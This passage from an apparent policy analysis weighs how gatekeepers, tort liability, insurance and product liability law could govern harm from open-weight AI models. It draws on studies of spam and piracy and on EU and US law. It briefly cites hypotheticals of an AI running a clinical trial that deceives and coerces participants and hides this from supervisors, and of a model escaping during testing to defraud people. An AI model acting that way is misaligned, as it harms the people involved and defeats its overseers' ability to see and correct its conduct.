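The commercial services still depend on many suppliers that could drop them. Researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College found 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes in early 2026, and Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) describes their reliance on ordinary companies for hosting, security certificates, advertising and email. Mantzarlis found that the largest nudifiers also depended on Cloudflare and Google. The survival of these sites is weak evidence that withdrawing services fails, because most suppliers have not yet tried it. MrDeepfakes closed within days of a supplier dropping it. However, at least two of the nudifiers sent users' photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An operator who loses a host can install such a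 model elsewhere.

Nearly all these measures fail to reach people who run a model on their own machine. They need no app store, advertiser or payment firm, and the American law applies to them only if they publish the result or threaten to. The EU ban, on its face, does not cover a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home, because the AI Act exempts personal use. An authority might argue that a person who alters a model has put a new system into service, since the Act's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*, includes supplying a system "for own use". But a provider must also do so under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes a private user. That leaves national criminal law to fill the gap. An EU directive of 2024 requires every member state except Denmark to punish people who make such images and then make them public, but it does not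 require them to punish people who keep the images to themselves.

Britain's creation offence covers private users, but an unshared image is as hard for the police to discover as a model kept at home. None of the studies above counts images made at home. The requests on 4chan suggest that there are many, since other users there produce fakes on demand. Yet commercial sites receive tens of millions of visits a month even though free models are available, so a large share of users evidently prefer a website to running a model themselves. Closing the websites would probably stop some of these users, but not the more skilled and determined ones.

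## Can hosts, app stores and payment firms hold back a model that anyone can copy?

Nudifier websites depend on hosts, advertisers and payment firms, and lawmakers have long relied on such firms to fight other kinds of wrongdoing. These firms are gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise gatekeepers for cooperating, as it can hold accountants and lawyers responsible for their clients' frauds. This approach appeals to regulators because there are far fewer gatekeepers than wrongdoers. It is harder to apply to an AI model that anyone can copy, because a person who has downloaded the file no longer needs anyone's cooperation to use it.

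### What makes a good gatekeeper

The approach works only if gatekeepers can detect misconduct cheaply, lose more by helping than by refusing, and are hard to go round.

Firms that deal with a business can detect misuse most easily. A card network can have someone buy from a merchant to find out what it sells, and an app store can try out an app, although many nudifiers got past Apple and Google by being presented as ordinary photo editors. A search engine can at least recognise an obvious query. A model host such as Hugging Face receives a file of numbers that no reviewer can read. Sometimes the model's name reveals its purpose, as when the uploader has named it after an actress. But to learn whether a model can write malware, the host has to run tests, and somebody may later fine-tune the model to do what it could not do in the tests. Reviewers at a code repository can read what people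 upload, but the code for training a dangerous model may look just like the code for training a harmless one. Cloud companies know how much computing a customer rents, but not necessarily what it is for.

A host earns almost nothing from a free upload, so it loses little by deleting one after a complaint, but testing every upload would cost far more. A cloud or payment company loses a paying customer when it refuses service, so it will probably refuse only if a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity would cost it more. Heavy penalties would also encourage hosts to delete any doubtful model, since they earn so little from keeping it. Van Loo writes in *The New Gatekeepers* that making large firms police others could help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give those firms power without accountability.

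Gatekeepers differ most in how easily people can get around them. Online shoppers in the West mostly pay through Visa or Mastercard, and iPhone owners get nearly all their apps from Apple. But if a search engine hides a website, people can still share the link, and if one company refuses to host it, thousands of others rent out servers. People can also send model weights directly from one computer to another, without a host. Cloud companies have more control over the use of the largest open-weight models, because these need several expensive chips to run and most users have to rent the hardware or use somebody else's service. The companies would lose that control if equally capable models ran on a gaming card.

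### The banks behind spam

The trade in goods advertised by spam email shows how much these differences matter. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They picked out the sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and recorded which companies had registered the domain names and hosted the servers. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money. Only 13 banks had handled the 76 orders for which they got payment details, and three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

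Some other suppliers were also concentrated. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But sellers could buy new domains in bulk for less than a dollar each and get new servers on demand. A new merchant account, which a seller needs to take card payments, required days or weeks of checks, and few banks knowingly accepted such risky customers. The researchers kept ordering for four months after the study. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared on the list. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the weakest point in the business, though nobody had yet tested this by cutting sellers off.

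### Cutting off merchant accounts

The test came soon afterwards, in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and the owners of well-known brands began making undercover purchases. A purchase revealed which bank had taken the money. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which told the bank to act against the merchant or face a fine.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks over two years. Whenever a merchant account went out of use, the researchers checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same seller. They had complaint records for 48 of these 233 accounts.

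| Next order from the same seller | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank took the money | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Another bank took the money | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints drove medicine sellers to other banks but did not make them more likely to stop selling. Software sellers stopped twice as often after a complaint, although 16 accounts are too few to prove much. The sellers' own statements are stronger evidence. In November 2011 one software network told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such networks had closed.

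McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The software campaign targeted every network and pursued each new account as soon as it appeared, so no bank had a reason to take these sellers on. The complaints about medicines were less consistent, and that trade was larger and more profitable. A seller who had to leave a bank could forfeit more than $1 million, even after finding another, because banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months.

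The sellers also adapted. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits, so two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent. Before Visa's new rules, about 90% of the pharmacies' card transactions carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One advertiser complained that only a tenth of his orders now went through. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy later described payment firms that shared blacklists to screen out test purchases.

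In 2012, sellers who turned to Bitcoin had little success. That finding is probably out of date, since Civitai stayed online after switching to cryptocurrency. A more basic limit for AI is that cutting off payment services works only against people who sell something, and someone who publishes model weights for free has no merchant account to lose.

### Blocking one piracy site, or fifty-three

Pirated films resemble open-weight models more closely, because people copy them for free and often give the copies away. British courts have ordered internet providers to block sites that offer pirated films. The films remain online, and a user can reach a blocked site through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the user appear to be in another country.

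In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. The blocks covered nearly everyone in the country, so the researchers had no unaffected group to compare against. They instead compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, expecting a block to change heavy users' habits more.

In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. Its users went to other piracy sites, a few turned to VPNs, and there was no lasting rise in visits to paid services such as Netflix. In 2013 the providers blocked 19 more sites, and affected users visited paid services about 8% more than they otherwise would have. After a further 53 blocks in 2014, the increase was between 7% and 12%, and visits to unblocked piracy sites fell as well. Smith, one of the researchers,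 estimated in an analysis of the 2014 round that total piracy fell by 22% among affected users.

Danaher and colleagues favour the explanation that replacements take effort to find. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but someone who loses all the familiar ones has to search for a new site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. A Netflix subscription may then seem worth the money. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to films stored elsewhere. In 2013 visits to the storage sites fell, but visits to sites using BitTorrent, another file-sharing method, did not. If the blocks had worked by frightening people, visits to both should have fallen.

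The 2014 data also include 122 people who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month. Their visits to piracy sites of all kinds fell from about 264 a month to 78, which is still more than two a day. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to visit less in the next.

These results cover only three months after each block. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a later study by members of the same team. Visits to legal services rose by 8.1% and 3.1% after two rounds of blocking in India and by 5.2% after one round in Brazil. Visits to unblocked piracy sites also rose in Brazil. An Italian study of more than two dozen sites found that the effects of blocking wore off. The film industry's trade association gives the team's research centre about $1 million a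 year, though the researchers say it has no influence on their findings.

Blocking would probably work less well against a dangerous model than against film piracy. A pirate comes back for every new film, so a block can get in the way repeatedly, but the user of a model needs to download it only once. Film pirates can also switch to a legal service, just as someone who wants help with ordinary programming can use a mainstream chatbot instead of a banned model. But someone who wants help attacking a hospital's computers has no lawful alternative and will keep looking.

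### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a chatbot app and publishes the weights of its models. In May 2025 Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), asked the company to withdraw the app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Authorities in Italy, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia were already taking action over DeepSeek, according to The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025).

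Kamp's notice obliged the two companies to review the app promptly, but left the decision to them. The app was still available in August. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that Google had declined to remove it and Apple had not replied. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complex data protection disputes. Google could detect the app effortlessly, and users would have had some trouble bypassing its store, so the weak point was the incentive to act.

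Removing the app would not have affected the model's weights. Kamp objected to the transfer of conversations, uploaded files and location data to Chinese servers, which does not happen when people run the model on their own computers. Her action was therefore not a failed attempt to suppress the model, but it does show that a rule about a service may have little to do with the weights behind it.

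The United States has gone further, but only for its own agencies. An order from the Department of Homeland Security, published in October 2026, bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they have. Cornelißen (2026), in *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden*, points out that the order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, but exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence services and classified systems. As a customer, a government can refuse to buy a model even when it cannot stop anyone from copying it. However, finding every product built on DeepSeek will be difficult. The order also does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

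### What a host can do about copies

A host can delete models that break its rules, but users may upload them elsewhere, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. Hosts could make this harder by sharing digital fingerprints of banned files and blocking uploads that match. But changing a single number in a file completely changes its standard fingerprint, so routine compression or conversion to another format also prevents a match. To catch an altered copy, a host would have to compare the weights or test how the model behaves.

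Deleting a model from the main library does have some effect, because the model no longer turns up in searches there and newcomers lose the instructions and user comments that would have helped them get it running. They may also hesitate to download a copy from a stranger. The larger rounds of piracy blocking worked because they made searching and learning harder in the same way, and these obstacles matter most to people with only a passing interest. As with piracy, one host acting alone would probably achieve little.

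People who build a business on a forbidden model are more exposed, because they have to advertise and take payments. The campaign against counterfeit software suggests that gatekeepers can drive such sellers out if they pursue every new account, but occasional complaints only make the sellers move. A company that uses the model internally is harder to reach, because it has no customers who might notice.

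These rules work against a determined user only until the first download. Such users can also supply everyone else by posting new copies or by using the model on request, as people on 4chan do with sexual fakes. Cheap training would weaken the gatekeepers further. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level will fall about a thousandfold in five years. Training a model as good as the best of 2024 would then cost roughly as much as a family car by 2029. At that price, a determined person who could not find a copy of a deleted model could train a replacement, and hosts would have nothing to delete unless that person uploaded it.

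## When does the threat of paying damages make developers careful?

If hosts and payment firms cannot keep a model out of circulation, courts can still order the people who built or released it to pay for the harm it does. Victims sue under tort law, which has two basic rules. Under negligence, the person who caused an accident pays only if a court finds that they took too little care, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), most accidents fall under negligence, and strict liability mainly covers unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives.

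Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other expenses come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and ordinary insurance is much cheaper. The main reason to have liability is therefore that people who expect to pay for an accident will try to prevent it.

### Lawsuits and safety rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of this theory. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), he compares the threat of a lawsuit with safety rules that people must follow before any harm occurs, and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

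The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own model better than an official does, which favours liability, because liability lets the company choose its precautions. A hobbyist, however, may know less than a government institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Liability also deters less if the person responsible couldn't pay for the harm or is unlikely to be sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may lose too little to make suing worthwhile. On the other hand, liability tends to cost less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to check everybody. Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this logic, since it leaves most everyday accidents to the courts and regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

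In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell combines the problems of payment and detection in one formula. A developer who spends x on care and then has a chance p(x) of causing harm h expects to bear a cost of

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that someone sues after the harm, y is the value of the developer's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The developer's cost equals society's only if a lawsuit is certain and the developer can pay in full. Otherwise the developer will take too little care.

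Shavell finds that a combination of liability and regulation usually works best. Fear of a lawsuit makes the most dangerous parties do more than the rules require, so the rules can be less strict for everyone. But if the chance of being sued is low enough, or the parties have few enough assets, liability adds nothing and only regulation can make them careful. Shavell assumes that the regulator can make people meet its standard before they start. No authority could do that to someone who trains an AI model at home unnoticed, so regulation may fail in the same cases as liability.

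### A developer with $200,000

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people who cannot pay the damages a court would award. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000. The same applies to large companies. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

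Suppose a developer can cut the chance of a $50 million harm from 1% to 0.1% by spending $20,000 on tests and safeguards before releasing a model. The expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) falls from $500,000 to $50,000. The developer spends $20,000, and society avoids $450,000 in expected harm.

The developer has $200,000 and faces strict liability. Without the tests, she can expect to pay $2,000 in damages, which is 1% of her assets. With them, she can expect to pay $200. The tests cost $20,000 and save her only $1,800, so she has no financial reason to run them. They would save her more than they cost only if she had more than about $2.2 million, since the saving is 0.9% of her assets. That threshold is higher if some developers who cause harm are never identified.

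| Rule | Share of culprits identified | Assets needed before care pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can always prove carelessness | All | $2.0 million |
| Strict liability | All | $2.2 million |
| Negligence, if victims can always prove carelessness | Half | $4.0 million |
| Strict liability | Half | $4.4 million |
| Strict liability | One in ten | $22 million |

A developer needs slightly less wealth for the threat of damages to make her careful under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence she owes nothing if she takes proper care, whereas under strict liability care only makes her less likely to owe damages. If courts identified fewer than about one culprit in 22, care under strict liability would cost even the richest developer more than it saved her in expected damages, because damages stop at $50 million.

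Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot pay from those who "disappear" because nobody catches them. The two problems need different remedies. If half the culprits are caught, courts can double the damages for those who are. When the harm is $50 million, doubling restores the incentive to be careful for a company with $100 million, but it makes no difference to someone with $200,000, who could not pay even the original amount. An anonymous hobbyist is usually both hard to catch and unable to pay.

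Liability also does little to stop her from releasing the model. She will release it untested if doing so is worth more than $2,000 to her, even though the expected harm is $500,000.

People consider more than expected dollars, and many would dread losing everything. But this developer would have to see that loss as about eleven times worse than its cash value for the tests to seem worth buying. Conscience or concern for her reputation may well persuade her to run them, but the threat of damages would then be only a small part of the reason.

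The result also depends on the harm being rare and enormous. If the same tests cut the chance of a $150,000 loss from 30% to 3%, they would save her, on average, $40,500 of her own money. Liability would then work as intended, provided victims could find her.

### Strict liability for AI

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that strict liability should be the main instrument for governing advanced AI, with other rules to fill the gaps. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a victim who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is hard when nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and courts do not count refraining from building the system as a precaution.

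American courts already apply strict liability to activities that remain very dangerous even when people are careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. He argues that negligence only requires developers to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability gives them a reason to look for better ones. Shavell's theory supports the related point that under negligence, a careful developer has no financial reason to limit how many risky models it releases.

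Strict liability helps most where carelessness is hard to prove. If victims could prove it in only one case in ten, the developer in the example would need to have $20 million before taking care made financial sense under negligence, but only $2.2 million under strict liability. A developer with $200,000 has far less than either amount, and if she posts the model anonymously, victims won't know whom to sue under either rule.

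### Compulsory insurance

People with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. Someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they could not have paid themselves. The law can require them to buy it anyway, as most American states do for car owners.

In the example, a fair premium for the full $50 million would be $500,000 without the tests and $50,000 with them. The $450,000 saving equals society's gain from the tests, so any developer who could afford the insurance would run them. But this works only if the insurer can check that she ran them. If it can't, she pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful than she had without insurance, because her own savings are no longer at risk.

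The tests and premium would cost her $70,000, more than a third of what she owns, so she might well give up the project. A careful release also costs society $70,000, so giving up would be the right outcome if the model were worth less than that. A minimum asset requirement for developers would be cruder. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out people whose activity is worthwhile. A rule requiring $50 million in assets would exclude a firm worth $5 million, even if it was willing to pay the whole $70,000.

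Weil proposes that the required insurance cover should rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and that developers should need it before training as well as before release. The insurer would also judge the risk, and would do so cautiously. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not proceed.

That gives insurers a lot of power over a risk for which they have almost no claims history. In the 1980s, after American courts had made it easier to sue manufacturers, doctors, day-care providers and makers of vaccines and aircraft struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all (Dean Ball, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). If insurers reacted to AI the same way, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban.

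An anonymous hobbyist would not buy liability insurance. Police can stop an uninsured driver on a public road, but nobody sees a training run on a gaming card at home. Some states have funds that pay people injured by uninsured motorists, and a similar fund could compensate the hobbyist's victims, but it would not make her more careful.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would bankrupt any company, and no insurer could cover them. Weil therefore wants courts to charge for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. They would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the actual harm.

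He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for their injuries.

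The legal obstacles are considerable. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award sums many times larger than the compensation, which here would be multiplied by 200. There is also no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks judges have the power to change these rules, but that legislatures are more likely to do so.

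Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2%, and an error by a factor of ten would change a $2 billion bill to $200 million or $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of knowing how the system had failed. That is fair, but a regulator who is unsure of the risk can start with cheap precautions, whereas a jury has to name a sum.

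Weil acknowledges that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few near misses. They might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. To discourage this, he would make the award depend heavily on how much the precautions against small accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Punitive damages also cannot directly deter a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, which is why he wants to collect them earlier.

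The proposal could change the behaviour of a company with billions of dollars. But if the hobbyist had run the clinical trial, the first $10 million in damages would have taken everything she owned, so the threat of another $2 billion would not deter her further.

### Liability further up the supply chain

The law can also make a richer party pay for the harm. Employers are often liable for what their employees do, and Shavell argues that this kind of liability reduces risk if the party held liable has assets at stake and can control the person who causes the harm.

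If the hobbyist fine-tuned a model she had downloaded, the obvious candidate for liability is its original developer. That company has money, and it could have tested the model, added safeguards or decided not to publish the weights. Once the weights are published, it has no control over her. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a biological weapon. He does not think it could be liable if the model helped Chinese laboratories catch up and an American rival responded by rushing out an unsafe system. He suggests regulating open models directly to address such indirect harms.

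Ball objects that any liability regime would in practice impose strict liability on developers of open-weight models, because a developer that keeps its weights private can always take more precautions. This is a real danger, but a court could avoid it by weighing the benefits of openness when it decides what care was reasonable. He also points out that people tend to sue whoever has the most money. The AI agent Manus came from a Chinese start-up and used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If a business had used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame.

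Cheap training would weaken this remedy more than any of the others. If a hobbyist trained her own model from scratch, victims would have no separate original developer to sue. They could turn to the host, if she had used one, or to the maker of her graphics card, which does not know what its customers compute.

### Criminal penalties

Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, though Shavell notes that it is costly for society. If a penalty applies only after harm occurs, a developer will weigh it by the chance of incurring it, as she would damages. If the police always caught her, she would buy the tests only if she dreaded the sentence as much as losing $2.2 million. If they caught one culprit in ten, she would have to dread it as much as losing $22 million. Some people may dread a long sentence that much, but others will ignore a 1% chance of disaster altogether.

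A law could instead punish anyone who releases a powerful model without testing it, even if it does no harm, so that punishment wouldn't depend on a rare accident. If the police caught one untested release in ten, a penalty that the developer considered as bad as losing $200,000 would be enough to deter her. But the police would have to notice the release and trace it to her, and they could do neither if she gave copies privately to people she trusted.

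### Protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight

Ball wants to move in the opposite direction from Weil and protect some developers from lawsuits. He accepts that a company should be liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping during a test and defrauding people. But like Howard, he objects to making it pay for harm customers cause by misusing a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks the rest of the economy will come to depend on AI in a similar way. Courts usually limit liability to harm the defendant could reasonably have foreseen, but Ball doubts this would narrow liability much for a product that can help with almost any human activity. He also fears that judges and juries without expertise would set the first safety standards through a series of unusual cases.

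Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of them and submit to yearly audits. In return, it would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by users' misuse. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke its standards. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and all its clients would immediately lose their protection. Ball would also consider limiting the protection to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

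Since 1957 American law has limited the liability of nuclear operators while regulating their plants. Weil thinks a similar bargain makes no sense for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe and nobody yet knows how to do that for a highly capable AI system. This criticism applies to Ball's proposal too. A certified developer would have less reason to look for dangers that its auditor had missed. But Ball's auditors would examine a model before anything went wrong, and their work would not depend on a near miss or on the developer being able to pay damages.

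So far, lawmakers have been more willing to adopt private auditors than protection from lawsuits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in personal injury and property damage cases. The bill stalled in 2025, and its supporters planned to change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. A summary from the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary system of independent assessments and mentions no protection from lawsuits. In Illinois, OpenAI has backed a bill that would limit developers' liability for very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

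Ball designed his scheme for the few companies at the frontier and does not expect it to control all AI development. It can attract only developers who fear being sued. For the developer with $200,000, complete protection from liability would be worth at most $2,000, which probably would not cover an annual audit, let alone $20,000 of tests. She would also have to give her name to apply for a certificate, even if she intended to stay anonymous.

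## Who would have to pay today for harm done by a cheaply trained model?

Suppose a hobbyist trains a model at home and posts the weights online for free. A stranger fine-tunes a copy on medical texts and uploads it to a free hosting site, and a start-up builds it into a health chatbot. A customer follows the chatbot's advice, stops taking a medicine she needs and ends up in hospital. A criminal downloads the same fine-tuned copy and uses it to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In both Europe and the United States, the customer would find it easiest to sue the start-up. The ransomware victims would have a good claim only against the criminal, and someone would have to find him first.

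### The start-up in Europe

The patient's best claim is under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. She still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Software now counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use only over the internet. The start-up is therefore a manufacturer, and it is also liable for defects in the free model inside its chatbot.

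A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not make an otherwise unsafe chatbot acceptable.

Proving a defect in a neural network would be very hard for the patient, so the directive makes it easier. If her chat log and medical records make her claim plausible, the court must order the start-up to disclose relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. The court presumes a defect if the start-up doesn't comply, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the start-up discloses everything but the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The directive lists machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she would not have to explain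 how the system works inside.

The start-up can rebut each of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. AI developers may rely heavily on this defence, because their models often fail in ways that no test revealed. However, the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to reconcile the defence with this statement. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

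Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for work, and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for people's financial losses. A clinic shut down by ransomware could not claim under the directive, though a patient injured as a result might.

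### A deadline that Austria will probably miss

According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers have long disputed whether those cover software. A chatbot already on sale would come under the new rules once its maker substantially modified it, which can happen through an update or the system's continuous learning.

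Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Consultation on a draft had ended only on 12 November. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so an injured Austrian cannot normally rely on it against a start-up until parliament acts. She might be able to sue the Austrian state for the delay.

### The people behind the model

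The directive does not cover the hobbyist. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and posting software in an open repository does not in itself count as commercial. If her licence were too restrictive to qualify as open source, she could still argue that she never placed a product on the market. She would lose this protection if she charged for the model, or if she took users' personal data in exchange and used it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

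A large company that gives away a model to attract customers is probably engaged in a commercial activity, as under the AI Act, so it has a weaker defence. It might argue that a bare file of weights is information, not software, since the directive does not cover "the mere source code of software". No court has yet decided this.

The fine-tuner could become a manufacturer too, because the law treats anyone as one who substantially modifies a product outside its original maker's control and then supplies it commercially. Unless product safety law sets a different test, a modification is substantial only if it increases the danger or creates a new one, and also changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee. Removing a model's safeguards would certainly increase the danger, but many developers of open-weight models expect people to do it, so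 the change may not count as unforeseen. The fine-tuner could also avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part he had not modified, but this would be difficult because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a neural network. His best defence, like the hobbyist's, is that he gave the model away and was not running a business.

A site that hosts models for free download is unlikely to be liable under the directive. An online marketplace can be liable if consumers buy from traders there, the marketplace gives the impression that it is the seller or controls the seller, and it fails for a month to name a responsible company in the EU. A library of free downloads doesn't fit that description. The EU's Digital Services Act also shields hosts from liability for illegal content until they know about it.

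The criminal is liable under national law for deliberate harm, but the victims would have to find him. They would struggle to hold anyone else liable under the directive, because they would have to show that a model is defective when it does what a criminal asks. Makers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as by children or inattentive workers, but the preamble refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" when it explains the rule on obvious malfunctions. If an attacker instead exploits a security flaw in the start-up's chatbot and a customer is hurt, the product itself is unsafe, and the start-up cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker.

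### The directive that the EU withdrew

Anyone whose loss falls outside the product rules has to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have been most useful to people who had lost money or suffered discrimination.

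Recent incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have revived the subject of liability (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Testing is a gap in liability rules because a developer can argue that a model still under test has not reached the market. But the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing liability rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

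### American claims

In the United States each state has its own law of negligence and product liability, but the main obstacles are similar.

| Defendant | What the claimant must usually prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up selling the chatbot | A defective design, a missing warning or carelessness, which caused the injury | The customer misused it; its answers are speech |
| Fine-tuner | Carelessness in changing or releasing the model, with foreseeable harm | Someone else's later decision caused the harm |
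| Hobbyist who trained the model | Carelessness in releasing it, with foreseeable harm | The same, and that others had altered the model |
| Host | Carelessness of its own, or knowing and substantial help with a wrong | Federal immunity for content that others provide |
| Criminal user | Deliberate harm | Few in law, but he may be untraceable or penniless |

Strict product liability generally applies to those in the business of supplying products, so a hobbyist who gives away a model's weights would mostly face negligence claims.

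The first important test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component. That theory could make a developer liable when its model is used in someone else's app. But the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

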